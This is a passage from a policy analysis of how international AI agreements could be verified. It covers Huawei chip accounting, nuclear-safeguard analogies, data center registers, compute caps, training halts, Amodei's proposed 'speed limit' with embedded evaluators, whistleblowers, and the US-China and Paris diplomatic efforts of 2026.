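Epoch AI's figures allow a rough version of this calculation for the 910C. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 by the end of March 2026, and about 105,000 of them were at Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: the VNET campus in Ulanqab and a Huawei campus in Wuhu. If the VNET campus uses 910Cs, Epoch AI's estimate for it corresponds to about 162,000 of them. If Wuhu also has as many as Horinger, the three sites hold about 372,000, or 41 percent of the total, and the other 535,000 are elsewhere.

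Both totals are uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 44 to 174 percent of the central estimate. If the figures for the other two sites were wrong by the same proportion and in the same direction, the three sites together would hold between 165,000 and 647,000 chips. The table shows how many chips would remain unlocated, given that range and an assumed error of 25 percent either way in the figure for Huawei's sales.

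| Chips sold | If 165,000 are at the three sites | If 372,000 are | If 647,000 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 680,000 | 515,000 | 308,000 | 33,000 |
| 907,000 | 742,000 | 535,000 | 260,000 |
| 1,134,000 | 969,000 | 762,000 | 487,000 |

The remainder could therefore be enough for between two and 73 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has examined. Finding those sites would reduce the remainder, but each new estimate based on cooling equipment would add its own error. Even if analysts located exactly 907,000 chips, a 25 percent error in the sales figure could leave another 227,000 unaccounted for.

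The balance would also not reveal whether other chips had been substituted for Ascends at Horinger, because the chip type there is inferred from Huawei's sales. If the racks actually held smuggled Nvidia chips, the calculation would count 105,000 Ascends as being at Horinger when they were running somewhere else.

### How nuclear inspectors do the same calculation

The IAEA requires a similar balance for nuclear material. In simplified form, it is:

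*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), each plant gives the IAEA an itemised list of its nuclear material, including the type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares these declarations with what its inspectors have found and with outside information, such as news reports and what other states tell it.

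Plants handle much of their nuclear material as powder or liquid, so they can measure it only approximately. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. In a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors at large plants therefore also use cameras, seals and checks of the plant's design.

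Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. Suppose a register listed all 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and inspectors could visit every site. If they tested 3,000 chips at random and found every one present and genuine, they could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 900 of the total were missing or fake. The outside estimates left a range of more than 900,000 chips.

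Krawec rates the feasibility of an AI version of the inventory list as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand one. A shared database of public information gets a high rating because researchers could build it without any government's consent. Epoch AI's databases already serve part of that purpose.

In other ways, chips are harder to monitor than uranium or plutonium. Nuclear material emits radiation, and its composition can reveal part of its history. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from North Korea and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A used AI chip carries no comparable record of the models it trained.

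The amount that matters also changes much faster for AI. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given training run. If inspectors kept the same standard, they would miss more serious violations every year.

AI chips differ from nuclear warheads mainly in number and purpose. The nuclear powers have thousands of warheads, all of them weapons, while the world has roughly 20 million advanced AI chips, most of which companies use for ordinary business.

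### A register of large data centers

A register would list every data center above a certain size, with its owner, its power capacity and perhaps its chips. Analysts can already check the entries for the largest sites against satellite images and permits, and inspectors with access could count the chips. Unlisted sites are the main weakness, since even Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

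The owner of an unlisted site gains whatever the site can compute before anyone notices it. A 45-megawatt site filled with H100s needs 90 days to perform 10^26 operations. If a satellite photographed it every three months and analysts took another month to recognise it, the run could be finished before anyone objected. If the threshold for registration were 20 megawatts, an owner could also stay within the rules by splitting the same work across three 15-megawatt sites, none of which would appear on the register.

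Military sites are another difficulty. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing it. They also recommend research into data centers built in containers, which inspectors could check and then keep monitoring after an army moved them to a secret location.

One way to decide what a register should count is to start with what can be observed, as negotiators did for missiles. The interim agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), had no on-site inspections. It limited missile launchers, mainly silos and tubes on submarines, because satellites could count them but couldn't count missiles in storage or the warheads inside a missile. Each side promised not to interfere with the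 other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers.

An AI agreement could likewise limit the power and cooling capacity of data centers and forbid owners from hiding cooling equipment. The comparison is imperfect because a long-range missile was of little use without a launcher, while a chip can work in any building with spare room and enough electricity.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 also had a rule for what satellites couldn't see. If a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it actually held. A data center register could similarly assume that every building contained the most efficient chips on the market. Horinger's three working buildings would then count as about 206,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. This would stop an owner from gaining by secretly installing better chips, but China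 would probably object to a rule that counted Huawei as having two and a half times its actual capacity.

### The dispute over inspections in 1963

Negotiators who wanted to ban underground nuclear tests could not rely on remote observation alone. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that seismometers could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

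Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from technical experts, since inspections also created opportunities for espionage. The sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have been likely to find a nuclear test by chance. If a year had 50 ambiguous tremors and one was a test, seven random inspections would have had a 14 percent chance of finding it, and three would have had a 6 percent chance. Random visits would work even less well for data centers, so inspectors would need evidence about which ones to visit. One survey counted more than 1,000 data centers in China. If only one of them had a hidden cluster, seven random visits would have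 less than a 1 percent chance of including it.

Later treaties allowed more inspections, but mostly at places the other side had declared. The New START treaty of 2010, for instance, allowed each side up to 18 a year. MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for counting chips. Such visits would work well for checking registered sites, but they wouldn't reveal unregistered ones.

### A cap on training compute

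To verify a cap on training compute, an observer has to know how many operations each training run used and whether several apparently separate runs contributed to one model. Nobody can see either from outside the data center. Auditors can check a company's own records today, but monitoring equipment that would make cheating harder is still at the prototype stage.

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which data center operators log what their chips do and the verifier tries to confirm enough of the log to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a country has a million H100s. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations takes 32,000 of them, or 3.2 percent, so the verifier would have to account for about 97 percent of the country's chip time. If algorithms improved sixfold over a year, the figure would rise to 99.5 percent. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it is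 hard to show how few chip-hours remain, and they judge this kind of cap difficult to verify overall.

They also expect that a ban would lead cheats to split a run across many smaller data centers, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

A developer that broke the agreement could copy the finished model and keep it even if inspectors later seized the chips, so verifiers would need to detect the training run before it finished. The IAEA has a similar deadline. It aims to detect missing separated plutonium within a month because a state could make a weapon from it in weeks. A data center the size of Colossus 1 could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, so a quarterly audit would come too late to stop the run. It might still deter a company that feared punishment.

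Daley considers a weaker agreement between the United States and China, meant to give warning rather than to slow either side down. Each side could do training runs above a threshold as long as it declared them in advance and let the other monitor them. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

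That might make the agreement easier to accept, but not easier to verify, because an undeclared run looks the same from outside whether large runs are banned or only have to be declared. Daley also thinks states would want the agreement only if neither side expected a small, temporary lead to become permanent. If a large lead would be decisive, the country in front would have little reason to give warning.

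### A halt to training with inference allowed

Under this agreement, data centers could keep serving customers but couldn't train new models. Inspectors would have to tell training from serving on every large group of chips, and they have no reliable way to do this yet.

Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in limiting the speed of links between groups of chips. A group might have 128 chips, with fast links inside it and a slow link to everything else. Inspectors would have to enter the building and monitor the equipment, but they wouldn't need to see any code.

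A party that cheated could do little with one such group alone. If its 128 chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, or 0.4 percent of 10^26. Training methods that need little communication would raise that figure. A slow link also would not stop approved models from generating training data for use on unmonitored chips.

Another option is a chip that can only do inference. MIRI notes that a market for inference chips already exists. These chips would probably train models inefficiently, if at all, but a determined state might still use them for training. Designers would therefore have to block training deliberately, and replacing the existing stock with such chips would take years.

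### A required wait before a stronger model helps build the next

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants to slow AI's contribution to its own development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes US legislation based on five principles. One is a speed limit, under which a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one.

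The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic still allows safety and security work during that time.

A verifier would need to know when a company finished training a model, whether it was significantly more capable than the company's previous model, and what the company's staff and their AI agents used it for. The verifier couldn't learn any of this from chip counts, satellite images or electricity meters. The same chips might be used to answer a customer's question about taxes or a researcher's question about a new training method.

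The best method available now is to place outside evaluators inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Evaluators from an organisation such as METR would have ongoing access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do. They could read records of how staff used a new model and talk to those staff. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

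Even they might struggle to recognise some violations, since a company could describe forbidden work as safety research. It could also use an unfinished version of the model before the waiting period began, unless the law covered that.

The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a new model doubles a company's rate of progress, and a company forbidden to use it gets no help from AI at all. A company that ignored a 90-day wait would then make 180 days' worth of ordinary progress in that time and gain 90 days on a competitor that waited. The real gain would be smaller than this rough upper limit, because the competitor could still use its older models.

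Even half that lead would matter. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that broke a 14-day rule would gain at most two weeks, so it would be less tempted to break that rule than a longer one, but the shorter wait would also achieve less.

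The proposal is for a US law, and an international version would also need evaluators inside Chinese companies. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American companies obeyed a 90-day wait while Chinese companies ignored it, they could therefore lose a large part of their lead.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

For several of these agreements, the most useful evidence might come from someone who worked on the violation. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including those about models, development practices and chip production. Outsiders already rely heavily on such people for what they know about Huawei. Anonymous sources identified who ran the chip plants in Shenzhen, revealed the prototype EUV machine and described how smugglers moved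 memory to China.

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know the secret. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of revealing it within a year, then:

*chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

If each of 500 people has a 0.2 percent chance per year of exposing a secret project, the project has a 63 percent chance of leaking within a year. With 50 people, the chance is about 10 percent. A 90-day project with 500 people would have about a 22 percent chance of leaking. These figures are illustrative, because a government can choose loyal staff and punish the families of those who leak. Even so, whistleblowers seem more likely to expose a secret fab, which takes years and many workers, than a single training run.

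Harack and colleagues judge that governments could set up checks based on personnel comparatively quickly, but that people may be unreliable and may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues would therefore use these checks alongside technical ones and not let an agreement depend on them alone.

Harack and colleagues value intelligence operations mainly for checking whether a declaration is true and complete. A spy or a cyberattack might find a hidden data center or steal a set of logs, but they doubt that either could provide reliable, continuing access to everything a rival computes.

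A tip is most useful when inspectors can follow it up. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and IAEA inspectors visited it early the next year. Without a right to visit, other governments would have to decide how much to trust an unnamed source, as they do now with the claim that a former Megaspeed executive helped send about 240,000 banned chips to China.

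### Whether to follow chips or search for sites

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, although they would do both. One reason is that distributed training may let many small sites act as one large one, which would make any single building less important. They also think concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, would mean fewer governments have to take part.

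The evidence from Huawei supports this preference only where verifiers have access to the supply chain. Without that access, the counts of 910C chips produced and located both have large errors, and the production count is no more reliable than the count of chips located.

Harack and colleagues don't rely on finding large sites either. They assume that developers can split training between data centers with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that treaties may have to cover even secret military uses. They would have the hardware in each data center produce hashes of its work, and would test samples in a neutral data center that both sides have checked. The hashes could come from security features already present in some AI chips or from new equipment on the network. They think that engineers might design and install the network equipment in as little as several months of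 focused effort, but that a robust system for checking computations would take a few years.

Those estimates depend on governments making a serious effort. By late 2026, engineers had barely started on much of the equipment, so the five years in the estimates have hardly begun. Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable without political will.

Daley doubts that better technology would settle the matter. He draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that shows compliance can also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. He argues that these problems make one another worse in AI. Each extra check may reveal secrets, and measures to protect those secrets leave more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations but also learn things they were not supposed to know. Domestic opponents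 of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

His objection is strongest for a cap on training, a halt to training or a required wait, because verifiers would have to learn something about a company's research. It is weaker for a register of large buildings, because rivals can already photograph their size and cooling equipment. A comparison with nuclear treaties also counts against an agreement on training. Some of those treaties rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and Daley warns that there may be no such balance in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

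### What governments said about verification in 2026

None of the main diplomatic initiatives of 2026 has yet produced a limit that inspectors could check. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help prevent misunderstandings, but each government would decide what to report through it.

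The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, just after the United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. An agreement to limit superintelligence would need at least a working definition to establish what counted as a violation.

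The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, has broader support, but neither of the two leading AI powers signed it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The declaration, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), presents AI safety as a shared responsibility that no state or company can manage alone.

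*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signers promised mechanisms to shut down AI systems and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA said the text was too weak. Under these terms, an outside tester could examine a company's model but would have no agreed standard for deciding whether it had failed.

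Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four proposed guardrails. One would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. This is more like Amodei's embedded evaluators than counting chips. Another would have developers report incidents quickly. None of the four mentions chips, data centers or limits on training. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
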